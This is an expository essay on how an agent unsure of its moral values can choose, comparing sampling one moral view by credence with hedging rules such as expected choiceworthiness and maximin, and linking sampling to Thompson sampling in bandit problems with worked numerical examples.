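# Acting under moral uncertainty: sampling one moral view or hedging across all of them

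## The decision facing an agent unsure of its values

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about what will happen. A person can know every relevant fact about a choice and still not know what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do either way, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she must still decide what to do with it.

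Philosophers have proposed several decision rules for people in Alice's position. She could act on one moral view drawn at random, in proportion to her confidence in it. She could always follow the view she finds most credible, or add up the value of each option across all the views. More cautiously, she could guard against the worst case. She could also treat the views as parties to a negotiation. These rules often lead to different choices in the same situation.

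### Options, moral views and credences

An agent unsure of its values must choose exactly one option from a set. It has some credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, in each of several moral views. A moral view (usually called a "moral theory" in the literature) is a complete account of which options are better or permitted, for example one precise version of utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues also let a single disputed point, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, stand in for a whole view. Each option has a degree of choiceworthiness on each view, which is the strength of the reasons the view provides for choosing it.

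Some moral views only rank options by choiceworthiness. Others also imply how the gaps between options compare, for instance that the gap between the worst option and the middle one is twice the gap between the middle one and the best. Numbers can represent such a view, but the zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a function CW represents the view, so does k × CW + c for any positive k and any c. So two separate views alone don't settle whether a gap of 10 on one is larger or smaller than a gap of 10 on the other. A claim about how gaps compare across views is an intertheoretic comparison, and some decision rules require one.

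Doubt about values can look very much like doubt about facts. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with two medical cases, the first taken from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Susan, a doctor, has a patient who is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition completely but kills a patient who has the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost cures both. Susan knows that the third drug is not the best one for her patient, whichever condition he has, but it would be reckless to give him anything else.

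In the second case, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, each survives with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that welfare adds up across individuals, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, giving everything to Anne is worth 50, splitting is worth 49, and giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0. If it counts as much as a human's, the same options are worth 50, 98 and 100. Splitting therefore falls short of the best option by 1 or 2 points, while each of the other options could fall short by 50. Susan knows all the relevant facts, yet her problem has almost the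 same structure as the one in the first case.

Several arguments suggest that people are often in this position. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points to persistent disagreement among thoughtful people and to moral change. Earlier societies accepted slavery and the exposure of infants, and later generations will probably find some present convictions just as perverse. MacAskill and colleagues add evidence of overconfidence, citing experiments in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those experiments used questions with checkable answers, so applying the finding to ethics is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, and the argument from disagreement does not depend on it.

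### What kind of "ought" a rule supplies

Suppose Susan splits the vial. Both of the moral views she takes seriously imply that she did something slightly wrong, yet it seems that she did what she ought to have done. "Ought" must have two senses here. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, distinguishes three. What an agent *objectively* ought to do depends only on how the world is, so nobody ought to give a friend rat poison for a headache. What an agent *subjectively* ought to do depends on its beliefs about the facts, so someone with good reason to think the poison is a painkiller ought, in this sense, to hand it over. What an agent *super-subjectively* ought to do depends on its doubts about morality as well. A decision rule for moral uncertainty is a theory of this third sense of "ought".

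MacAskill and colleagues use the word "appropriate" for the same thing. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. Their simplest evidence for such a standard is the case of Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral weight, which would make the two dishes equally good, but she gives some credence to the view that it matters. Choosing the foie gras looks like a mistake whether or not animal welfare matters, because the risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other.

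Most people will accept that much, but it rarely helps, since few real choices include an option that is at least as good as the others on every view.

### The case against the whole question

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty itself affects what a person should do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues from blame. She holds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively ought not to have done it. If moral beliefs help determine what a person subjectively ought to do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and acts on it is blameless. Harman's counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people for its financial interests. She considers him a clear example of someone who is blameworthy. In another of her examples, Bob has taught his son to drive and promised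 to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to some conservative speeches, he gives 10% credence to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, a rule that weighs moral views by what is at stake on each would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should clearly teach Sue, and that what a person ought to do usually depends on the true morality and the person's beliefs about non-moral facts.

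Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, objects to the motive for playing it safe. In his example, Martha is almost sure, and correctly so, that eating steak is permissible. If she orders tofu purely to be safe, she is acting on a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, rather than on concern for the cow, whose interests she has already considered. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this a fetish, because good people care about honesty, fairness and their children, not about rightness as such. Hedden more tentatively doubts that we need a sense of "ought" that takes moral ignorance into account. We need one that takes factual ignorance into account because facts are often out of reach and ignorance of them excuses people. But anyone who reflects well enough may be able to discover fundamental moral truths, and philosophers dispute whether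 ignorance of them excuses anybody.

The main reply, from Sepielli's *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), is that "follow the true moral theory" is no use to a person who does not know which theory that is. Someone who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but is unsure what that is, can only make the best try at it, and a rule for moral uncertainty is meant to specify what the best try would be. This reply does not require that a person who follows the rule escapes blame. In Bob's case, Sepielli argues that the relevant probabilities are those people assert when they say "there is a slight chance that...", which can differ from the agent's own credences. Sepielli puts the chance that women have a "proper role" away from the steering wheel at about zero. This lets people who judge Bob keep their verdict, but it is less help to Bob himself, who would put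 the chance at one in ten.

The charge of fetishism is weaker than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decent person can care both about the cow and about acting rightly, and that a person who cared about only one of these would be missing something. Weatherson allows that avoiding an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding is not fetishistic. An agent who is unsure whether kindness or honesty weighs more then faces the same kind of problem as Susan, without being motivated by a bare concern for rightness. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, goes further and denies that the quality of an agent's motive bears on whether the norm is true.

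An agent who is unsure about morality may also be unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on in a regress. MacAskill and colleagues reply that no human being is actually in doubt at every level at once, and that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same difficulty over what makes a choice rational. This reply does more to show that others share the problem than to solve it. But even if Harman is right about Max and the regress has no tidy solution, an agent holding a vial would still need some way of deciding, and that need is enough reason to compare decision rules.

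### From the casuists to the present

Long before the current literature, Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries argued about what a person may do when respectable authorities disagree on a point of conscience. MacAskill and colleagues trace the discussion through Bartolomé de Medina's 1577 commentary on Aquinas, Pascal's *Lettres provinciales* (1657) and Alphonsus Liguori's eighteenth-century moral theology. The dispute centred on probabilism, which *Casuistry and Probabilism* describes as the doctrine that a person could follow an opinion with weighty reasons behind it even if a more probable opinion stood against it.

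"Probable" here mainly described a proposition supported by sufficient reasons or authoritative voices, according to The School of Salamanca, a dictionary of that tradition's legal and political language. It did not yet mean a numerical chance. Probabilism thus permitted individuals to choose among tenable opinions, whereas the modern rule of following the most credible view would forbid acting on any other. By the second half of the seventeenth century, the doctrine had become synonymous with moral decadence, a reputation that Tutino (2018), in *Uncertainty in post-Reformation Catholicism*, thinks undeserved.

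The modern debate goes back at least to the 1980s and has drawn more on decision theory than on theology. Hedden traces the problem of intertheoretic comparisons to work published in 1989. In 1996, Edward Gracely argued that judgements made by different ethical theories are not comparable, and defended acting on the theory with the highest credence. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) instead proposed a method for making different theories comparable and weighing them together. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that discussed the topic at length. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness by default, with exceptions when some moral views lack the numerical values this requires. The subject has since spread into neighbouring fields. For example, *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*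 (Van de Poel, 2025) applies it to the question of when people may impose risks on others, which research on risk had mostly treated without considering moral uncertainty.

### A numerical example

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. An agent has four options, A to D, and divides its credence among three moral views, T1, T2 and T3. Each entry is the choiceworthiness of one option according to one view.

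| Option | T1 (credence 50%) | T2 (credence 30%) | T3 (credence 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 9 |

We assume for now that all the numbers share a scale, so the gap of 40 between C and A on T3 really is four times as large as the gap of 10 between A and C on T1. This is a substantial assumption, and not every rule needs it.

A, B and C are each best on a different view and worth little or nothing on the other two. D is second-best on all three. No option is at least as good as another on every view, so the reasoning that settled Jane's choice of dinner cannot rule any of them out.

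The sampling rule draws one view at random, with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and picks the best option on that view. It therefore has a 50% chance of picking A, a 30% chance of picking B and a 20% chance of picking C. My Favourite Theory always acts on the view with the highest credence, so it picks A. The expected-value rule multiplies each entry by the credence in its view, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total, which is C. Maximin, a worst-case rule, picks the option whose lowest entry is highest, which is D.

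The last two verdicts show that "hedging" is ambiguous, so anyone who recommends it under moral uncertainty has to say which sense they mean. Tarsney uses "moral hedging" for weighing the reasons on every view by both the likelihood of the view and the strength of those reasons. Weatherson has in mind something closer to playing it safe, where the agent takes the option that is acceptable even if an unlikely view turns out to be true. In Susan's second case, both senses favor splitting the vial, which has the highest expected value and is nearly the best option on either view. In the table, an agent that weighs views by their stakes chooses C, which is worth nothing on views that hold 80% of its credence, while an agent that wants an acceptable result on every view chooses D and gives up the chance of 40.

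A single choice also shows only part of how a rule works, since agents choose repeatedly and among other people. One test is whether the agent's choices are consistent over time, or whether it starts a project because of T1 and drops it the next week because of T2. Another is whether somebody could exploit the agent by offering it a series of trades, each of which its rule approves, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. A third is whether the people who deal with the agent can predict what it will do. Someone who knows this table and knows that the agent follows My Favourite Theory can predict that it will choose A, but if the agent samples, they can only give the probability of each option.

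## Drawing one moral view at random

### The rule and its origins

Written out in full, the sampling rule has four steps:

1. List the moral views in which the agent has some credence, with credences that add up to 100%.
2. Draw one view, giving each a chance equal to the agent's credence in it.
3. Choose the option that is best on that view.
4. Keep acting on that view until the schedule calls for another draw.

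Jacobs proposed this way of handling moral uncertainty in *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sortition means choosing officials by lot. In Jacobs's example, an agent has 1% credence in Kantian ethics, 30.42% in average utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by average welfare, and 68.58% in total utilitarianism, which judges them by the sum. The agent lays the three views end to end on a scale from 0 to 100, giving each a length equal to its credence, and generates a random number. The number is 31, which falls between 1 and 31.42, so the agent acts on average utilitarianism. Jacobs offered the idea tentatively and thought a variation on maximising expected choiceworthiness was probably better.

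Voting theorists already knew this procedure as random dictatorship. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) described it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and choosing whatever that ballot ranks first, and he listed it among his "unattractive examples". Its main attraction is that it never gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) explain in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that, when no voter has ties, it is the only method that has this property, treats voters alike, and never selects an option that everyone ranks below another. Preventing misreporting is of little use to an agent choosing among moral views, because the agent fills in all the ballots itself and there are no voters who could lie. The rule therefore needs a different defence in ethics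 from the one it has in politics.

### How often to draw again

The four natural schedules for redrawing all give a view the same average share of the agent's choices, as long as the agent's credences stay the same. They differ in how far the actual share can stray from that average and in how often the agent changes course. Take T3, which has a credence of 20% in the numerical example, and a run of 100 equally important choices.

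An agent that draws at every choice will act on T3 about 20 times, and rarely fewer than 12 or more than 28. It may also act on one view in the morning and another in the afternoon. Drawing at fixed intervals, such as once a day, gives it time to finish what it starts. But if each interval covers ten choices, the agent has an 11% chance of never drawing T3 in the whole run. Jacobs also points out that people who meet the agent on a day when it is acting on a very unlikely view will get the wrong impression of it.

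In Jacobs's main version, the agent redraws whenever it updates its credences. It then changes course only when it has learned something, but the change need not match what it learned. If an argument raises the agent's credence in T3 from 20% to 21%, the new draw could move it from T1 to T2. If the agent instead never redraws, it is perfectly consistent, but T3 has a 20% chance of governing all 100 choices and an 80% chance of governing none.

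Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, observe that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. Flipping a coin for each of the couple's many everyday decisions would be better, because each one matters less and the advantages even out. The same reasoning favours drawing a moral view often rather than once, although an agent that keeps switching views can undo its own work.

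### The case for sampling

Step 3 uses only the best option on each view, so the agent never has to decide whether a gap of 40 on T3 is larger than a gap of 10 on T1. Multiplying every T3 entry in the numerical example by a thousand would not change any option's chance of being chosen. The rule also works for moral views that only rank options.

The sampling rule limits fanaticism, in which a view with a tiny credence controls a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. A view with a credence of one in a million has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding any given choice, however high those stakes are. The protection is weaker for an agent that draws often. Over a million choices, such a view has about a 63% chance of deciding at least one, and the rule doesn't limit what the agent may then do.

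Many people also think that the influence of a moral view should match the agent's confidence in it. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) consider a donor torn between a view that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that the donor should divide the money in proportion to the two credences. Most choices cannot be divided this way, but a lottery can give each view a chance of being acted on that matches the agent's credence in it. An agent with 51% credence in one view and 49% in another would then act on the second nearly half the time, whereas under My Favourite Theory the agent would never act on it.

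How the agent counts its views makes no difference either. Suppose it realises that T1 is two slightly different views, each with a credence of 25%, and that A is best on both. T2, at 30%, is now the most credible single view, so an agent following My Favourite Theory switches from A to B, even though it has learned nothing that counts against A. A keeps its 50% chance of being chosen under the sampling rule. This is an advantage because it is often arbitrary whether two versions of utilitarianism count as one view or two.

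### Stakes, ties and unpopular acts

The sampling rule depends only on which option is best on each view, so it ignores how much is at stake. One reader of Jacobs's post imagined an agent split evenly between average and total utilitarianism. A measure that restricts the growth of an animal population would be worth +5 on the average view and −100 on the total view, while doing nothing would be worth 0 on both. The sampling rule gives the measure a 50% chance. Another reader replied that sensitivity to stakes is not obviously a virtue, since it lets an unlikely view with high stakes outweigh the others. The objection also works only if the 5 and the 100 are on the same scale, which people who favour sampling may well deny.

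Some of the rule's verdicts look wrong even without any such assumption. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man called George into its path. The agent has 10% credence in a view that requires the push and 90% in a view that forbids it. Dividing resources in proportion to credence doesn't give an answer, because a push can't be divided. Sampling does, by giving the agent a 10% chance of pushing George. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the agent should leave him alone.

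Ties cause a different problem. Two years after the original post, Jacobs and the mathematician Jobst Heitzig returned to the rule in *resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*. They imagine an agent deciding whether to punch someone, where one view permits both punching and not punching and all the others forbid punching. If the agent draws the permissive view, the two options tie, so the rule allows the punch, although refraining is better on every other view and no worse on this one. The same would happen to Jane, the diner choosing between foie gras and risotto, if she drew the view that animal welfare has no moral weight. Avoiding this mistake was the simplest requirement anyone set for a rule for moral uncertainty, and the basic sampling rule doesn't meet it.

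### A compromise that beats the lottery

The most serious objection concerns the draw itself. Before the agent draws, it faces a lottery over A, B and C. The value of this lottery on each view is the average of the entries for these three options, weighted by their chances:

- On T1, it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6.
- On T2, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.
- On T3, it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.

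Option D is worth 6, 6 and 9. It is better than the lottery on every view the agent gives any credence, but the agent can never choose it under the sampling rule because it is not the best option on any of those views.

This result doesn't depend on comparing values across views, because each comparison stays within one column of the table. Rescaling T3, for example, would change the 8 and the 9 by the same factor. The result does require each view to measure the gaps between options and to value a lottery at its average result. If T1 only ranked the options A, D, B, C, we couldn't tell whether it favors D for certain over a gamble that might yield A. An agent whose views only rank options can resist the objection, but most defenders of sampling want the rule to cover views with numbers as well.

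The example did not depend on carefully chosen numbers either. Suppose two views have credences of 60% and 40%, and each one's best option is worth 1 on that view and 0 on the other. The lottery is worth 0.6 on the first view and 0.4 on the second, so a compromise worth 0.61 and 0.41 beats it on both. Gibbard used a case of this kind to prove that, with three or more options, a voting method that gives nobody a reason to lie can avoid such lotteries only by giving all the power to one fixed voter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a compromise worth 0.7 on each of two views, which beats the lottery on both as long as neither credence is above 70%.

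Lotteries also do badly by the standard of expected choiceworthiness, whether or not a compromise is available. If a lottery gives options x₁, x₂, … the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, its expected choiceworthiness V is

V(lottery) = q₁V(x₁) + q₂V(x₂) + …

The lottery's expected choiceworthiness is a weighted average of those of the options it might select, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, and it equals the highest only when all those options are tied. In the numerical example, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 5, B of 4 and C of 8, so the lottery is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.3. Choosing C outright is worth 2.7 more. An agent that cares about expected value therefore needs some further reason to randomise, such as a chance to learn from the results.

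### Whether fairness is a reason to draw

Jacobs lists fairness among the rule's advantages. When two people have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin treats them fairly even though it doesn't increase the total benefit. One of Jacobs's readers extended this to moral views, comparing a view with very high stakes to a pushy friend who always decides where the group goes for dinner.

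A friend who never gets to choose the restaurant has lost something, but a moral view has no interests, so nobody wrongs a false view by ignoring it. Whatever the view is about, such as the welfare of animals, may deserve protection. If animals do matter, it isn't clear why a 20% chance of excellent treatment would be fairer to them than decent treatment for certain.

Fairness also doesn't support the lottery when D is available. If T1, T2 and T3 were three people whose interests matched the table, all of them would prefer D, and a draw would make each worse off for the sake of treating them equally. The fairness argument is stronger if D is unavailable, because each remaining option is worth nothing on at least one view, while the draw has some value on all three.

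Even then, this value exists only before the draw. Afterwards, the agent is left with A, B or C and the same zeros as if it had chosen that option directly. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make a similar point about voting by lottery, which may lose its appeal if an option that almost everyone rejected wins. Heitzig and Simmons argue that lotteries are fair because they are proportional over many individual decisions. The fairness argument is therefore strongest for frequent draws on small matters where no good compromise exists, and it offers little support for settling a single momentous choice by lot.

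### Repairing the rule

Jacobs and Heitzig's first repair breaks ties by drawing again. If several options tie for best on the view drawn, the agent discards the rest and draws another view to choose among the tied options, repeating until one option is left. In the punching case, an agent that draws the permissive view keeps drawing until it reaches a view that forbids the punch, so it never punches anyone.

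Newberry and Ord's example of Kira ordering dinner shows how the redraw changes the odds. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a view that forbids pork but allows the other two dishes. If she draws this last view, she rules out the pie and draws again. The human-welfare and vertebrate views both prefer the linguine to the curry, and they hold 70 of the other 80 percentage points, so the second draw selects the linguine seven times in eight. Overall, the pie has a 40% chance, the linguine 47.5% and the curry 12.5%. Kira therefore has a substantial chance of eating pork, although 60% of her credence is in views that rule it out. The curry is the least likely choice,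 although Newberry and Ord expect no view to object to it strongly.

Redrawing also doesn't solve the problem of stakes. Jacobs and Heitzig change the punching case so that on one view punching is worth 0.0002 and refraining 0.0001, while on all the others punching is worth 0 and refraining 1,000. The first view doesn't produce a tie, so an agent that draws it punches without drawing again.

The repair can even produce a lottery that is worse than another one on every view, however large or small the gaps between options are. Brandl and colleagues demonstrate this with four voters, who could equally be four moral views with the same credence:

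| Voter | Ranking of options a to d, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Drawing voters in random order gives a and b a chance of 5/12 each, and c and d 1/12 each. Option c wins, for example, when voter 4 breaks voter 1's tie. All four voters would do better with an even chance of a or b. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four options, every extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters alike and all options alike either allows such losses or gives some voter a reason to lie. Lying is not a concern between moral views, so the theorem does not rule out an extension that avoids these losses for them.

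#### Runoff rounds

The second proposal from Jacobs and Heitzig replaces the single draw with three. They first consider letting every view veto the options that are impermissible on it, but reject this because a single view, however unlikely, could then block almost everything. Instead, the agent draws one view in each round, with the usual chances. In the first round, it eliminates the options that are impermissible on the view drawn. In the second, it eliminates those towards which the view drawn is neutral. In the third, it chooses the best of what remains. If a draw would eliminate every remaining option, as nihilism might by being neutral about all of them, the agent draws again. Their worked example has the following values:

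| Option | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 10 | neutral | 13 |
| S | impermissible | 10 | −10, impermissible |

Suppose the agent draws View 1, then View 2, then View 3. View 1 eliminates S and View 2 eliminates R. P is better than Q on View 3, so the agent chooses P, although R would have been best on that view.

Runoffs can give a compromise option such as D a better chance. Suppose that, in the numerical example, every option worth 0 on a view is also impermissible on it. The early rounds then often remove A, B or C, and D's chance rises from 0 to 47%, while A has a 25% chance, B 24% and C 4%. But this lottery is worth about 5.8 on T1, 5.2 on T2 and 5.8 on T3, so choosing D outright would still be better on all three. The agent also needs to know which options each view permits, and a simple maximising theory treats every option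 except the best as impermissible. The seriousness of an objection still makes no difference, because a minor prohibition eliminates an option in the same way as a grave one.

#### Convex randomisation

The third proposal takes the size of values into account. It treats each moral view as a point in space, with one coordinate for the value of each option. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 6 on one view, 5 and 4 on another, and 1 and 2 on a third. The convex hull of these views, the shape a tight rubber band would make around the points, is a triangle with corners at (1, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 2). The agent picks a point at random inside the triangle and chooses the option with the larger coordinate there. At the point (2, 3), it chooses the second option. The first option has the larger coordinate in only one twelfth of the triangle, so the agent chooses the second eleven times in twelve.

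Each point inside the hull is a mixture of the views that gives every view some weight. In effect, the agent adds up value across the views using random weights. It can therefore never punch someone in the original example, because punching is worse on every view that forbids it and better on none, so it is worse on any such mixture. Adding a near-copy of an existing view barely changes the hull, so splitting views also makes little difference.

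Convex randomisation has serious drawbacks. It requires all the views to share a scale, so it loses the main attraction of sampling. It does not use credences, though Jacobs and Heitzig present this as an advantage for people who cannot or will not assign them. It also needs more views than options, because otherwise the hull is flat and has no interior.

The numerical example has only three views for four options, but the agent could still pick a point within the flat triangle that the views form. It would choose C about 69% of the time, B 13%, A 10% and D 8%. The large entry on T3 has the most influence on these probabilities, even though the agent has just 20% credence in that view. The resulting lottery is worth less than 2 on both T1 and T2, while the simple draw is worth 5.6 on T1 and 3 on T2. Jacobs and Heitzig acknowledge that the method remains open to fanaticism, though less so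 than maximising expected choiceworthiness. They suggest normalising the views' values, or giving each view a fixed budget of choiceworthiness to distribute over the agent's lifetime.

Randomness also makes an agent harder to coordinate with, so Jacobs and Heitzig offer a version that always uses the centroid, the hull's centre of gravity. With three views, this is the average of the three points. In the numerical example, it gives A 3.3, B 4, C 13.3 and D 7, so the agent always chooses C, as it would under an expected-value rule with equal credence in each view. They also propose an alternative for people who find this too rigid, a random draw that favours points near the centroid. How strongly it favours them depends on how much the agent values consistency.

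#### Conditional approval

An idea from Heitzig's earlier work with Simmons on voting suits the case of D better. In their method, MaxParC (short for "Maximal Partial Consensus"), each voter gives every option a rating from 0 to 100. A rating of 60 means that the voter approves of the option if fewer than 60% of all voters don't approve of it. Once the approvals are settled, somebody draws one ballot at random. Of the options that this ballot's voter approves of, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

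Moral views could replace the voters, with each view getting ballots in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Suppose an option's rating on each view is its value as a percentage of the value of that view's best option. D's ratings are then 60, 60 and 22.5. All three views count as approving of D, so D wins whichever ballot the agent draws. If D were unavailable, A, B and C would have their usual chances of winning.

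Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions and found that average voter satisfaction was 57% for drawing a single ballot, 61% for MaxParC and around 67% for four familiar majoritarian methods. Results from simulated voters are only loose evidence about moral views, but they fit the expectation that leaving room for compromise improves on a plain draw.

The ratings are difficult to set. An option with a positive rating on every view is certain to win, so a compromise worth only 1% of the best option on each view could displace a plain random draw that is better on all of them. An agent can prevent this by giving an option a positive rating on a view only if it is better than the plain draw on that view. The agent then needs to know how large the differences in value between options are within each view, but it still doesn't have to compare them across views.

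## Why sampling suits learning about facts, and what carries over to values

The sampling rule is much older as a way of learning about facts. In 1933, William R. Thompson asked how doctors could find out which of two drugs is better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) describes his suggestion that if one drug currently has a probability P of being better, a proportion P of future patients should get it and the rest should get the other. This keeps a good drug in use even after a run of bad luck.

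Researchers now call this Thompson sampling or posterior sampling. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) defines it as choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal, which is the probability that it is optimal given the evidence. This is the rule from the previous section, with hypotheses about the world in place of moral views.

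### Testing two drugs

Suppose a doctor knows that drug X cures 50% of patients. Drug Y is new, and cures either 70% or 30%. Decision theorists call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, because the doctor has two options and learns how well they pay only by trying them. One round of Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. The doctor starts with a prior, here 40% credence that Y cures 70% and 60% credence that it cures 30%.
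2. The doctor draws one of these two hypotheses, with chances of 40% and 60%.
3. The doctor gives the drug that is better on the hypothesis drawn. Suppose this is Y.
4. The patient recovers or does not.
5. The doctor updates. If the patient recovers, the credence that Y is the better drug rises to (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 61%. If not, it falls to about 22%.

The next patient then has a 61% or a 22% chance of getting Y. As results accumulate, the doctor puts nearly all their credence in one hypothesis and almost always gives the better drug, so the randomness fades by itself.

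A doctor who thinks only about the next patient will never try Y. On the prior, Y has a 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% chance of curing that patient, which is worse than X. The doctor therefore gives X, learns nothing about Y, and faces the same choice with every later patient, even if Y would cure 70% of them.

### What the guarantees cover

Theorists measure a learning rule by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, proved that with K options, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most

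2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)).

With two options, this comes to about 4,300 over 10,000 rounds, or an average loss of at most 0.43 per round. Over a million rounds it comes to about 52,000, or at most 0.05 per round, and the average keeps falling towards zero with more rounds. Over 100 rounds the bound is 312, which is uninformative because nobody can lose more than 100.

The proof relies on the fact that, given the evidence so far, the option the agent draws and the option that is truly best have the same probability distribution. Any optimistic estimate of the options' rewards that depends only on that evidence therefore has the same average for both. So the agent's expected loss is roughly the gap between the optimistic estimate and the true reward of the option it picked, and this gap shrinks each time the agent picks that option.

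The bound is an average over the agent's own prior, so it assumes the prior is reasonable. If the agent gives 1% credence to a hypothesis that should get 50%, the guarantee can be 50 times weaker.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the analysis to environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent observes only part of its surroundings. Their agent samples a complete hypothesis about its environment, follows the best plan for that hypothesis, and samples again only after a period long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about. If the true environment is on a countable list of hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability, the expected gap between the agent's results and the best possible results tends to zero.

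For total regret to grow more slowly than time, the environment must also be recoverable, meaning that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can still get most of the value by switching to the best plan. The proof also requires conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards, and it gives no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues warn that their standard does not discourage an agent from walking into traps. Once the agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal.

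They also describe a case in which Thompson sampling does badly. Suppose one lever always pays 0.99. Of 100 other levers, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the agent has no idea which one pays. The safe lever isn't the best on any hypothesis, so the agent never pulls it while searching and wastes about 50 rounds on average. Pulling the safe lever 100 times would have earned only 1 less in total than pulling the best lever every time. Option D in the numerical example is in the same position as the safe lever, so this weakness isn't peculiar to ethics.

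### Sampling as a maximisation

An agent can also arrive at the sampling rule by maximising a certain kind of average. For example, an agent might have credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in three hypotheses, which favour actions A, B and C respectively. It has to choose the probabilities a, b and c of taking these actions. The agent's chance of acting correctly is a if the first hypothesis is true, b if the second is true, and c if the third is true.

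The ordinary average of these chances, weighted by credence, is 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c. It is highest when a = 1, so an agent that maximises it always chooses A. The geometric mean multiplies the chances together instead, with the credences as exponents:

G = a^0.5 × b^0.3 × c^0.2

Maximising G is the same as maximising its logarithm, 0.5 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.2 ln c. Shifting a sliver of probability from B to A raises the first term at a rate of 0.5/a and lowers the second at a rate of 0.3/b. At the maximum no such shift can help, so

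0.5/a = 0.3/b = 0.2/c.

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, which equal the credences. G is then about 0.357, compared with 0.333 if the agent gives all three actions equal chances, 0.283 if it splits them 80–10–10, and 0 if it always chooses A.

As the last figure shows, the geometric mean drops to zero if any hypothesis with some credence has no chance of being acted on, so every such hypothesis must get a share. Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains between parties, also uses a geometric mean. The derivation won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think that each hypothesis deserves a share. The derivation also ignores the stakes, as the sampling rule does.

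### A fear that the agent never tests

Giving every hypothesis a share helps an agent learn. Defenders of Thompson sampling illustrate this with an example. Suppose a walker chooses each day between a road worth 0.6 and a forest path worth 1, or 0 if wolves attack. There are no wolves, but the walker has 50% credence that there are. If the walker maximises expected value one day at a time, the path is worth 0.5, so the walker takes the road every day. The walker never learns that there are no wolves, because the true and false hypotheses predict the same things on the road. A walker who follows the most credible hypothesis has the same problem if the credence in wolves is 51%.

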